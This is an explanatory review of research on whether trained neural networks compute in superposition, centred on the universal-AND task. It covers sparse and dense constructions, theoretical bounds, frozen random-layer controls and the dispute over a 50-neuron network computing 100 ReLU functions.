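# Do trained neural networks learn to compute in superposition? The universal-AND question

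## What the question asks and the construction behind it

Computation in superposition is a proposed way for one layer of a neural network to compute more functions of its input than the layer has neurons. The layer spreads each function across many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many functions. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. In January 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni showed by construction, in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, that a layer can do this for a simple logical task. They left open whether training leads networks to such solutions, and experiments on small trained networks have since produced conflicting answers.

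### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear function, a network with many layers could compute only what a single layer of sums can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

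A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "mentions a dog". Here features are usually true or false, 1 or 0. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated features instead of just one. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions (a layer of d neurons has d dimensions) by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Researchers call this error interference, and it stays manageable when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

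How many features a layer can hold also depends on the decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

All of this concerns storing features, which takes relatively few dimensions because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. But a network also has to produce new features from old ones. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni give the example of a feature for the name Will Smith, which is true when the previous word is "will" AND the present word is "smith". A weighted sum can't compute this AND exactly, so the network needs a nonlinear step, and a layer has only as many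 of those as it has neurons.

The calculation is very different if the number of neurons is unlimited. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the stored vector must be when every AND of two stored features has its own threshold unit. Suppose s of the m features are active, with s growing more slowly than any power of m, and the threshold is midway between the values it has to separate. Then about 8s log m dimensions suffice for every AND to be correct with high probability. For the expected number of errors to vanish, the figure doubles, because rare cases produce many errors at once. The vector therefore has enough room for all the ANDs, and computation in superposition concerns the case where units are scarce and the functions have to share them.

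### The universal-AND task

Mendel and Hänni posed the task that made this precise, and Vaintrob found the first construction that solved it. They called the task universal AND, or U-AND. A single layer of d ReLU neurons receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them equal to 1 at the same time. For every pair of inputs x_i and x_j, there must be a readoff vector, a fixed list of d weights, such that the weighted sum of the activations is close to 1 when both inputs are 1 and close to 0 otherwise. The aim is to use far fewer than m(m − 1)/2 neurons, the number of pairs.

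"Close" has a strict meaning here. A readoff is ε-accurate if it is never off by more than ε on any allowed input, so a good average is not enough. (Training usually minimises an average, which can favour other solutions.)

The baseline solution uses one neuron per pair and is exact, since ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. AND is a more general choice than it looks, because other logical functions are weighted sums of ANDs. For example, XOR ("exactly one of the two") is x_i + x_j − 2(x_i AND x_j), so anything that can read the inputs and their ANDs accurately can also read every XOR. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of networks trained on the task, treats the readout as a stand-in for whatever later layers might use. No one supposes that a real network contains a huge output layer listing all the pairs.

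The accuracy requirement matters because a linear formula can give a crude answer without any neurons. The formula (x_i + x_j)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4 when both inputs are off, 1/4 when one is on and 3/4 when both are on, so it is always wrong by exactly 1/4, whichever pair is chosen and whatever other inputs are active. No linear formula has a smaller worst-case error. For any such formula, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the values at (1,0) and (0,1), whereas the correct sums are 1 and 0. The four errors must account for this difference of 1, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

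An error of 1/4 is also too large for later layers to compute with reliably. Suppose a later layer needs (x_1 AND x_2) + (x_3 AND x_4). Adding the two crude readoffs gives (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/2 − 1/2, which doesn't depend on how the inputs were paired. It equals 1/2 both when only x_1 and x_2 are on, where the right answer is 1, and when only x_1 and x_3 are on, where the right answer is 0. To count as computing the ANDs, a layer must get the error well below 1/4.

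### The sparse construction

In the solution, each neuron connects to each input independently with probability p. The weight is 1 if they are connected and 0 otherwise, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore detects when two or more of its connected inputs are on at once. It outputs 0 when at most one is on, 1 when two are on, 2 when three are on, and so on.

To read off x_i AND x_j, take the neurons that connect to both and average their activations. There are three cases to check:

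- If both inputs are on, every neuron in the group outputs at least 1, and more if it also connects to some third active input.
- If only one of the two is on, a neuron in the group stays at 0 unless it connects to another active input.
- If neither is on, a neuron fires only when it connects to at least two other active inputs, which is rarer still.

A single neuron is poor evidence for any one pair because it also fires for many others. But each pair has its own group of neurons, and the groups overlap only a little, so averaging over a pair's group reduces the effect of false positives.

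Take m = 1,000 inputs, which makes 499,500 pairs, and d = 10,000 neurons with p = 0.1. Each neuron connects to about 100 inputs and so serves about 5,000 pairs. Each pair has about dp² = 100 neurons in common, and about 10 of those 100 also connect to any given third input. With x_i, x_j and one further input on, then, some 90 neurons output 1 and 10 output 2, for an average of about 1.1. With x_j off instead, 90 output 0 and 10 output 1, for an average of about 0.1. More active inputs push the readoff up further:

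| Other inputs active | Readoff, neither on | Readoff, one on | Readoff, both on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With five other inputs active, a pair with only one input on already reads 0.5, which is why the construction needs sparse inputs.

These figures are averages over the random wiring, but ε-accuracy concerns the worst case. There are about half a billion ways to choose a pair and a third input, and the share of the pair's neurons that also connect to the third input varies by chance. A binomial estimate puts the largest false reading with one further input active at somewhat over 0.3, compared with an average of 0.1. That is worse than the error of 1/4 achievable without any neurons, although subtracting a constant from every readoff would roughly halve it. Lowering p reduces the expected error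 but leaves each pair with fewer neurons to average over. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni noted that it might not help the worst case.

### How many neurons it takes

The construction is most useful when m is large. The prescribed connection probability is p = log²m/√d, so each pair shares about log⁴m neurons, enough to make it very unlikely that any pair's group is far from the expected size. Lawrence Chan joined the original three for a formal treatment, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, August 2024). Its Theorem 1 shows that, for fixed s, a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough to compute every pairwise AND to within ε. The number of pairs grows like m², while the number of neurons grows only like a power of log m.

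Theorem 1 assumes that each input arrives on its own coordinate. Theorem 2 covers the case where the inputs are themselves in superposition, as they would be inside a deep network. The idea of the proof is to give the inputs nearly perpendicular directions, so that a linear map recovers each one up to a small error, and to fold that map into the weights of the sparse construction.

The paper gives two different figures for the width this requires. The abstract gives about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and Theorem 2 gives about √m. For a million inputs, these come to about 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

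The proofs do not fully settle the matter. Hänni and colleagues state in the main text that careful tracking of the errors yields √m, but they do not show that tracking there or in the appendix. In the appendix, √m appears as a corollary of a theorem about a chosen list of pairs, where m is the number of pairs, not the number of inputs. The only theorem that states m^(2/3) concerns deep circuits, where a layer that cleans up errors follows each layer of ANDs. The clean-up works only while m stays below about d^(3/2), so d must be at least about m^(2/3).

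The January post contains a rough argument that gives the same power for a single layer. Each neuron connects to about mp inputs, and each input adds a random error of about 1/√d to the neuron's sum. These errors partly cancel, so their total is about √(mp/d), and neurons start to misfire when this approaches 1. With p near 1/√d, that happens at m of about d^(3/2). This argument supports d of about m^(2/3) for this construction, while √m still needs its missing step. A separate result in the paper, for random weights, lets m be any fixed power of d, so neither is a lower bound on d.

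Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds, which limit how far a better design could go. If one architecture can compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs by changing only its parameters, those parameters must hold enough information to specify the list, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the layers are n neurons by n neurons and each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Merely storing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons, exponentially fewer than computing them requires.

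Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly meets their bound, using about √m′ log m′ neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links this near-quadratic capacity to a threshold after each stage. It contrasts this with the d^(3/2) capacity of Hänni and colleagues' method, which keeps features only approximately readable between layers.

Theorem 1 needs a width of only a few powers of log m, far less than the square root of the number of pairs, but it does not contradict the lower bound because its set-up is easier. As Adler and Shavit point out, only the neurons are in superposition in that set-up. The inputs come in on m separate coordinates, and the readoff vectors, one for each pair, do not count towards the width.

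### Small networks fall outside the theory

These results are asymptotic, and at ordinary sizes the formulas can require more neurons than the one-neuron-per-pair solution. The figures here use natural logarithms, set every constant to 1 and ignore the factor 1/ε². For m = 1,000, log⁸m is about 5.2 million neurons, ten times as many as one neuron per pair. For a million inputs it is about 1.3 billion, against roughly 500 billion pairs, and the saving becomes large only at that scale. Asking for ε = 0.1 would multiply the neuron counts by a hundred. The worked example above needed only 10,000 neurons because it used p = 0.1, where the prescription would have given 0.48, and because it required only good averages.

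A reader raised the same problem under the January post, after the authors had mentioned an experiment with 100 inputs and 100 neurons. At m = d = 100, the prescribed p is log²(100)/√100, or about 2.1, which is not a valid probability. The authors replied that they had designed the construction for the limit of large d and made no predictions about errors at any particular width. They also did not expect trained networks to have weights of exactly 0 and 1, and thought real networks would probably do "a messier thing which is (potentially substantially) more efficient".

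They had some reason to think better solutions exist. If the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, a different construction handles vastly more features for the same width, and they did not know whether ReLU networks could match it. A trained network of 100 neurons cannot contain the sparse construction as prescribed, so not finding it there is little evidence about whether such networks compute in superposition. Answering that question requires examining what the networks learned.

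### The open question

The post's summary ends with a list of directions for empirical work. The first is "Training toy models to understand if NNs can learn U-AND and related tasks" (NNs are neural networks) and "how learned algorithms differ". Another is to look for computation in superposition in small language models. A longer list at the end of the post includes finding concrete tasks that require such a construction, so that someone could train a network on them and see whether it finds the low-loss solution.

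"Can networks learn U-AND" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

The easiest test to run is whether the ANDs can be read off a layer's activations. Researchers fit readoff vectors to the activations and measure the errors, preferably the largest ones. This test is also the easiest to pass, because the ANDs can already be read off a wide enough layer with random weights. Passing it may therefore provide no evidence about what the network learned in training.

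Testing whether training built the circuit means checking how the layer's weights differ from their random starting values, whether they show a pattern that explains the accuracy, and whether the trained layer does better than an untrained one of the same width. A network might also reach a low loss without superposition, such as by giving each neuron one function and ignoring the remaining functions.

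Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni raised the difficulty that later parts of the network may not use the ANDs their construction computes. Each of its neurons can be described, without mentioning superposition, as detecting whether at least two features in a certain subset are on. If the next layer only adds up those detectors, there is no reason to say that the network computes half a million ANDs. That description becomes right when later parts of the network take particular ANDs as their inputs. A toy model whose readout was trained to report every pair cannot show whether networks do this on their own, because the experimenter has built that use into the task. In a language model, Hänni and colleagues warn, a probe that detects some combination of features is not strong evidence that the model uses it.

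## The case for dense circuits and for random weights

Adam Newgas, an independent researcher, reported in *Compressed Computation* (July 2025) that networks trained on the universal-AND task learn to solve it, but not with the sparse construction. His trained layers were dense, with every neuron taking every input and contributing to every output. It is less clear how much training helps, because a layer of untrained random weights does much the same thing.

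### The circuit that training found

Newgas's standard network had m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 neurons, with exactly s = 3 inputs on at a time. A trainable linear readout had to output the AND of every pair of inputs, 4,950 in all. At any time, 3 pairs have both inputs on, 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither, so a network could score well by always outputting 0. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally. He also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes every weight towards zero.

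After training, each neuron's weights were close to one of two values, typically about 0.1 with probability 0.75 and about −0.25 otherwise. There was no visible pattern in which inputs received which value.

To see how such a layer computes x_1 AND x_2, sort its neurons by the weights they give to those two inputs. Class A gives 0.1 to both and class C gives −0.25 to both. Class B1 gives 0.1 to x_1 and −0.25 to x_2, and class B2 does the reverse. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input on, the activations are:

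| Class | Neither on | Only x_1 on | Only x_2 on | Both on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readoff: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Without the ReLU it would be 0 in every column, because the weights in A and C have the same total as those in B1 and B2. When one input is on, the ReLU removes equal amounts from both sides of the subtraction, so they still cancel. When both are on, it sets every class except A to 0, so the two sides no longer cancel.

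Other active inputs disturb these values, but in a different way from the sparse construction, where interference always pushes the readoff up. Suppose x_2 is off. Classes A and B1 then respond alike on average, and so do B2 and C, whatever else is on. The interference therefore averages out to zero and leaves only random scatter. For the typical weights above, with 1,000 neurons and three inputs on, a direct calculation gives:

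| Inputs of the pair that are on | Other inputs on | Average readoff | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| One | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Both | 1 | 1.05 | 0.03 |

The scatter is largest when neither input is on, because all four classes are then active and class C, with only about 62 neurons, counts as much as class A, with about 562. In roughly 3% of those cases, the readoff errs by more than 1/4, the error a linear formula achieves without any neurons. A trained readout may do better than this simple one, but Newgas judged his networks by average loss, which does not establish that they were ε-accurate. The two standards can give very different results. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, a layer of threshold units got at least one output wrong in 85% of trials, although the expected share of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹.

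The two-valued pattern appeared at almost every width Newgas tried, from 20 neurons to 10,000, with more noise in the narrower layers. It depended more on sparsity than on width. From about s = 10, training began to settle on worse solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks computed roughly 0.4(x_i + x_j), which is linear and not an AND. In others, the first layer stayed at its random starting values and only the readout learned. Newgas's earlier forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, also reports that the two values became less distinct when the number of active inputs varied during training.

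### Why the circuit is dense

Newgas argues that the dense circuit is more accurate. Connecting each neuron to more inputs makes it noisier, but it also lets the readoff for each pair of inputs average over more neurons. Ignoring constants, he estimates the variance of a readoff at s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d log²m) for the sparse construction, so the dense circuit has lower variance when s is below √d/log²m.

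At his settings that limit is about 1.5, and the networks had s = 3, so by the formula the sparse construction should be better, yet training produced the dense circuit. Restoring the constants in his derivation makes the mismatch worse. For m = 100 and s = 3, the dense circuit would become better only at about 470,000 neurons.

But the formula is unreliable at this size. The sparse recipe would connect each neuron to each input with probability 0.67, which is not sparse. If one input of a pair is on and two inputs outside the pair are also on, the readout for that pair would average about 1.3, when the correct answer is 0. Newgas's comparison omits this error because it covers only the spread around the average.

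A fairer comparison gives the sparse construction its best connection probability at 1,000 neurons, about 0.1. Even with a suitable constant subtracted from every readoff and the three cases weighted equally, the sparse construction's mean squared error is roughly twice that of the dense circuit in the table. Newgas's conclusion therefore seems right for his main experiment, though his formula does not support it there.

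But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because training produced the dense circuit even with 4,950 neurons, which is enough to give every pair its own neuron and make no errors. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas attributes this to weight decay, which he thinks makes the dense circuit preferable "even though it is a bit more noisy".

This is plausible because weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and so penalises many small weights less than a few large ones. With the typical values above, the dense circuit at 4,950 neurons has about a third of the total squared weight of the exact solution. Training the same network without weight decay would test this explanation, but Newgas does not report such a run.

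### Random weights already give the ANDs

In Theorem 3, Hänni and colleagues consider an untrained layer whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and whose biases are all 0. They state that about 1/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to make every pairwise AND readable to within ε, except with negligible probability.

The proof gives an explicit readoff for each pair of inputs. A neuron counts positively if its weights for the two inputs have the same sign, and negatively if they have opposite signs. The readoff multiplies the total by a scaling factor.

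When x_j is off, a neuron's weight for x_j doesn't affect the neuron's activation, but the sign of that weight still determines whether the readoff adds or subtracts the activation. Since the sign is random, the additions and subtractions cancel on average. The same happens when both inputs are off.

When both inputs are on, a neuron's two weights for them reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs. The signal for the AND is the resulting difference in average activation between these two groups of neurons. If no other input is on and the weights have variance 1, the average is about 0.80 for neurons whose two weights have the same sign and 0.33 for the rest.

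Further active inputs shrink the difference, roughly in proportion to 1/√s, so the scaling factor has to grow with the number of active inputs, and a factor that suits three is too small for ten. The fuller proof in the appendix handles this by assuming that all input vectors have nearly the same length. When they don't, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that even out the lengths.

The trained circuit works the same way. Its two weight values have opposite signs, so classes A and C are the neurons whose weights have matching signs, and B1 and B2 are those whose weights have different signs. A reader of *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* pointed out that the 2024 paper already contained a dense construction with Gaussian weights. Newgas replied that the exact distribution makes little difference. He suggested that two-valued weights do slightly better because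 every neuron contributes fully, whereas some Gaussian weights are close to zero.

Theorem 3 guarantees that good readoffs exist, but not that a probe fitted to finite data will find them. Shi and colleagues note the same limitation for the sparse construction. Testing whether a probe can find them requires an experiment that trains only the readout and keeps the first layer random.

### The frozen layer as a control

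Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni ran such an experiment before they had the proof, and described it in the comments under their January 2024 post. They trained narrow one-layer networks on U-AND and on the corresponding XOR task. Then they gave the first layer new random weights, froze it and trained only the readoffs. The errors were about as small as before.

They called this weak evidence because they did not yet know how small the errors had to be for the task to count as learned. They also wanted to try other loss functions and longer training. They showed results for 100 inputs and 100 neurons. Most of the errors were below the worst-case error of 1/4 that a linear formula achieves, but the largest were not, so the frozen layer did not beat the formula on worst-case error. The XOR result is harder to dismiss, because no linear formula for XOR has a worst-case error below 1/2.

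Newgas repeated the test with his own networks and found a similar pattern of readout weights when the first layer was frozen. The learned two-valued weights lowered the loss, but only by a constant factor. He therefore offers a second interpretation of his results, that a linear readout can recover any Boolean function of sparse inputs, with some error, if a layer mixes those inputs in sufficiently random directions.

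A constant-factor improvement is still useful in practice. If the squared error falls in proportion to 1/d, halving it has the same effect as doubling the number of neurons. But the layer could already do most of what it does now with its random weights before training.

A trained network's performance can therefore be attributed to training only if it beats a frozen random layer. The two layers should have the same width, separately fitted readouts, and the same measure of error. Some networks pass a test of this kind by a wide margin. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on a different task, computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they report a loss about 56 times higher for a random network than for their trained one.

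### When only some of the ANDs matter

U-AND may leave training little to improve, because the task requires every pair equally and random weights already treat all pairs alike. A task that needs only certain ANDs leaves more room for training to improve on random weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on such tasks. Each network had to decide whether a fixed Boolean formula, usually an OR of several ANDs, was true.

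One network had 16 inputs and 16 neurons, and its target formula contained eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one of them. The two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights on the neurons that pushed the output towards "true". For example, inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair, and both had positive weights on the same six neurons. Different pairs shared neurons, so a single neuron could serve four of the eight ANDs. Neurons that pushed the output towards "false" tended to give paired inputs weights of opposite sign, so they fired when only one of the two was on.

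This is the same sign-agreement readoff, but with signs arranged by training. In a random layer, the weights from any two inputs have the same sign on about half the neurons. Here, for inputs that belonged together, the signs matched or differed on each neuron, whichever helped. The pattern was clear enough that Adler and colleagues could almost always reconstruct the whole formula from the first-layer weights, provided the network was trained on enough data.

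They also compared trained weights with random ones, using 32 inputs and ANDs of four inputs each. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 neurons that pushed towards "true" and had positive weights on all four of its inputs, compared with about two expected by chance. In a smaller network that they followed through training, this pattern began at about the chance level and reached its final frequency within two passes through the data. The weights were dense in these networks too, with about half positive.

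These results are also relevant to the weight-decay explanation. The first network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so each AND could have had its own neuron, but the codes still overlapped. Adler and colleagues suggest that many more solutions have overlapping codes than don't, so gradient descent is more likely to find one that does. The same reasoning could explain why Newgas's networks stayed dense even when they had one neuron available per pair.

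The networks did not, however, compute more functions than they had neurons. With four-input ANDs, errors began to accumulate once there were as many ANDs as neurons, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not really achieve superposition. Networks with several outputs had a similar limit. With 32 neurons, accuracy was 97% for 16 ANDs spread over two outputs and 95% for 24 ANDs over three, but it fell to about two-thirds for 32 ANDs over four. Adler and colleagues mention that networks can handle many more ANDs when each has only two inputs, the case closest to U-AND.

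## The dispute over a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons

The networks that Adler and colleagues trained shared neurons among ANDs, but they did not compute more functions than they had neurons. Researchers have made stronger claims about a simpler task, in which a network receives 100 numbers and has to apply a ReLU to each using a layer of only 50 neurons. In 2025 researchers reported that a trained network seemed to do this. A second paper argued that the success was an artefact, and a third argued that a different loss function does produce computation in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work.

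### An earlier candidate

The idea of computing in superposition is older than U-AND. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs. An exact solution takes two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the inputs were sparse enough, training produced neurons that each processed several inputs.

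Researchers disagree on whether the 2022 absolute-value network counts as a trained example of computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues list it as one, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that there were none until very recently. The answer depends largely on whether the outputs may be nonlinear. Each output of the 2022 network had its own bias and ReLU, which could cut small amounts of interference to zero, so the network had one nonlinear unit for every function in addition to the shared layer. U-AND allows only a linear readout, so all the nonlinear computation has to happen in the shared neurons. By that stricter standard, the network shows that training can make functions share neurons, but not that it can produce a network that computes more functions than it has nonlinear units.

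### The compressed-computation model

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the 50-neuron network to test attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method splits a network's weights into components so that only a few matter for any one input. A network whose functions share neurons is a demanding test because examining one neuron at a time can't separate the functions.

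Each of the 100 inputs is zero 99% of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a vector in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where each input has its own direction, given by a unit vector. The 50 neurons take their inputs from this vector, and a residual connection adds the vector to their output in the same space. Output i is the dot product of this sum with the direction of input i. The target is x_i + ReLU(x_i), so the residual connection should supply x_i and the neurons should supply ReLU(x_i).

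The natural baseline is the naive solution, which gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and none to the other 50. An active input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For an input without a neuron, the squared error is x² when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, which averages to ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. Half of the inputs have this error and half have none, so the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833, per active input.

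The trained network did better than that and treated all 100 inputs nearly alike. An input of 1 gave an output of about 1.6, when the target was 2. The decomposition method also worked well. It found components that each computed the function of a single input, although some also computed part of the function of a second input.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They could not confirm this, so they used a separate name, "compressed computation". They reported choosing 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution there. In smaller spaces it did worse, which they attributed to interference.

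### The mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) make the case against the model in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Their analysis, first posted in June 2025, starts from the fact that 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular.

Write E for the matrix whose columns are the 100 directions, and N(x) for what the neurons contribute to the outputs. The residual connection contributes EᵀEx, which would equal x only if the directions were exactly perpendicular. The error that training tries to reduce is therefore

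EᵀEx + N(x) − x − ReLU(x) = N(x) − [ReLU(x) + Mx], where M = I − EᵀE.

So the neurons learn to produce ReLU(x) + Mx rather than ReLU(x). The Mx term mixes a little of every other input into each output. The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries are negated dot products between random directions, typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size.

This rewriting turns the original model into a plain layer of 50 neurons with an adjustable M, which makes the explanation testable. Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the original results with this layer. When they then set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they instead drew M at random and increased the size of its entries from zero, the loss fell steadily until the entries reached about 0.03, then rose.

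The mixing might still have helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. To check this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets. Its loss went straight back to that of the naive solution.

They did not fully explain what the original network does. The directions that its neurons read and write lie mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. A network they built by hand from M alone also beat the naive loss and responded similarly to the size of M, but its loss stayed above the trained network's. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. The loss of 0.0833 is also not quite the right baseline when M isn't zero, because a naive solution would then also have to handle the mixing term. The baseline is exact on clean targets, where the advantage disappears. That result also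 came from single runs, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later trained ten networks on clean targets with squared error and got the naive solution again.

### Why squared error favours the naive solution

Without the mixing, the network ignored half its inputs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had argued in their January 2024 post that squared error discourages superposition, and a short calculation shows how it does so in this task.

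When only one input is active, with a value of 1, it produces a pattern of activity in the 50 neurons, which the readout turns into 100 outputs. Doing this for each of the 100 inputs gives a 100-by-100 table, with one row per input. The ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the readout computes every row from only 50 neurons, so the table's rank is at most 50, and by the Eckart–Young theorem of linear algebra, its squared errors add up to at least 50.

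The naive solution reaches this minimum, with no error on 50 inputs and an error of 1 on each of the others, for a total of 50. A network that shares its neurons evenly can at best match that total. Each input is then output at half its correct value, which gives a squared error of 1/4, and leaks into the other 99 outputs, which adds another 1/4 in total. Over 100 inputs, the error is again 50. When several inputs are active, sharing adds more error, because a negative input can cancel part of a positive one on a neuron that both use. The naive solution therefore probably has the lower error overall.

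The same reasoning suggests why mixing helped. Adding M to the target makes the ideal table I + M, so some combinations of inputs count for more than others. The network can lower its error by using its 50 neurons for the combinations that count most, which is consistent with the neuron directions Bhagat and colleagues found. For a symmetric random M like the one the embedding creates, a rough estimate is that mixing helps most when M's entries are about 0.028 in size, where the loss is about a quarter below the naive loss. That is close to the size of the entries in the original model and to the size at which the measured loss stopped falling.

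If the loss uses fourth powers instead of squared errors, the naive solution still totals 50, because it has 50 errors of 1. With even sharing, an error of 1/2 contributes only 1/16, and the leaks, at about 0.05 per output, contribute almost nothing, so the total is about 6. Scaling up the readout lowers the total further, until each input comes out at about 0.82 of its proper value. Sharing loses its advantage when the exponent falls to exactly 2, so any higher exponent should favour it.

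### Training with a different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran this test in July 2026. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained 50 neurons without biases to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Each input was nonzero with probability q = 0.02, so two were active on average. They varied only the exponent of the loss.

To see whether a network handled all inputs or only some, they measured the error on each input and divided the standard deviation of these errors by their mean. The result is 0 for a network that treats all inputs alike and 1 for a network that handles half its inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Under L2 loss the score was 0.999. With loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046 and hardly varied over ten training runs. Restoring the random embedding without the residual connection made no difference, so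 the residual connection had caused the problem in the original model.

In the solution under L4 loss, each input has large positive weights, about 0.34, to five to seven neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this set of neurons the input's codeword. The input's weights to all other neurons are slightly negative, about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, and two codewords share about half a neuron on average.

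A positive input therefore activates its own codeword and little else. A negative input pushes its codeword below zero, where the ReLU cuts it off, and only weakly activates the other neurons. This is how the network gets the ReLU of each input without giving any input its own neuron. The readout is close to a scaled version of the first layer's pseudoinverse, the linear map that comes closest to undoing that layer. Outputs are about 0.81 of their correct value, almost exactly what the calculation for even sharing gives.

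Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the role of the codewords by swapping them. They placed one input's activations on the codeword neurons of another input and applied the readout. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the second input's output was the largest. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the input, and their exact activations matter little. The test covers only one active input at a time, so it does not show how well the network performs under interference.

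They also replaced the trained weights with a description that has just three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all others, and a scale for the readout. The resulting losses, relative to the trained network, are:

| Network | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
| --- | --- |
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of five neurons, evenly spread, overlaps minimised | 1.12 |
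| Random codewords of five neurons | 1.90 |
| Naive solution with a constant added to the ignored outputs | about 26 |
| Naive solution | about 28 |
| "Random network" | about 56 |

The naive solution cannot be improved much without sharing neurons, so a loss 28 times lower is strong evidence that this network does share them. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, but this explains only about two-thirds of the variation among the large weights.

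### How much training contributes

The last row of the table can't serve as the frozen-layer control that the U-AND experiments needed, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not define the random network or say whether they trained any part of it. A network that always outputs zero has twice the naive solution's loss, or about 56, because it fails on all 100 inputs rather than 50. The random network does no better than this. A readout fitted to a frozen random layer could match that loss by setting all its weights to zero, and would probably do much better.

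The row for random codewords is a more useful comparison. It shows that the trained wiring is less than a factor of two better than random wiring, provided that the random wiring is sparse and has suitable weights. Training helped mainly by finding a sparse code of this kind, which it does not do under L2 loss.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a revised version of a May 2026 preprint by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, makes another comparison with random weights, using models retrained under both losses. Its diagnostic is based on each input's leverage, the share of the input's own value that comes back in the table of outputs above when the readout is the pseudoinverse. With 50 neurons, the leverages of the 100 inputs must add up to 50. Under L4 loss they all lay between 0.48 and 0.52, so the total was shared almost evenly. Under L2 loss they ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, as expected if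 the network keeps some inputs and drops others.

When leverage is even, the average interference in a linear readout stays close to its theoretical minimum. The L4 network was within 0.1% of that minimum, while the L2 network had about 19 times as much interference. But untrained random weights came within 2%, so being near the minimum is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

A stricter measure did separate trained weights from random ones. It is the largest number of inputs that can be on while a linear rule with a threshold can still always tell whether the hardest input to read is among them. That number was four for the L4 network and three for random weights. Under L2 loss, the hardest input was unreadable even when only one input was on. The measure depends only on the first layer, so the L4 network's gain over random weights must come from training that layer. The gain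 is modest and did not keep growing with network size. On a continuous version of the measure, the gain was 1.3 inputs at 50 neurons, 1.8 at 200 and 1.6 at 400.

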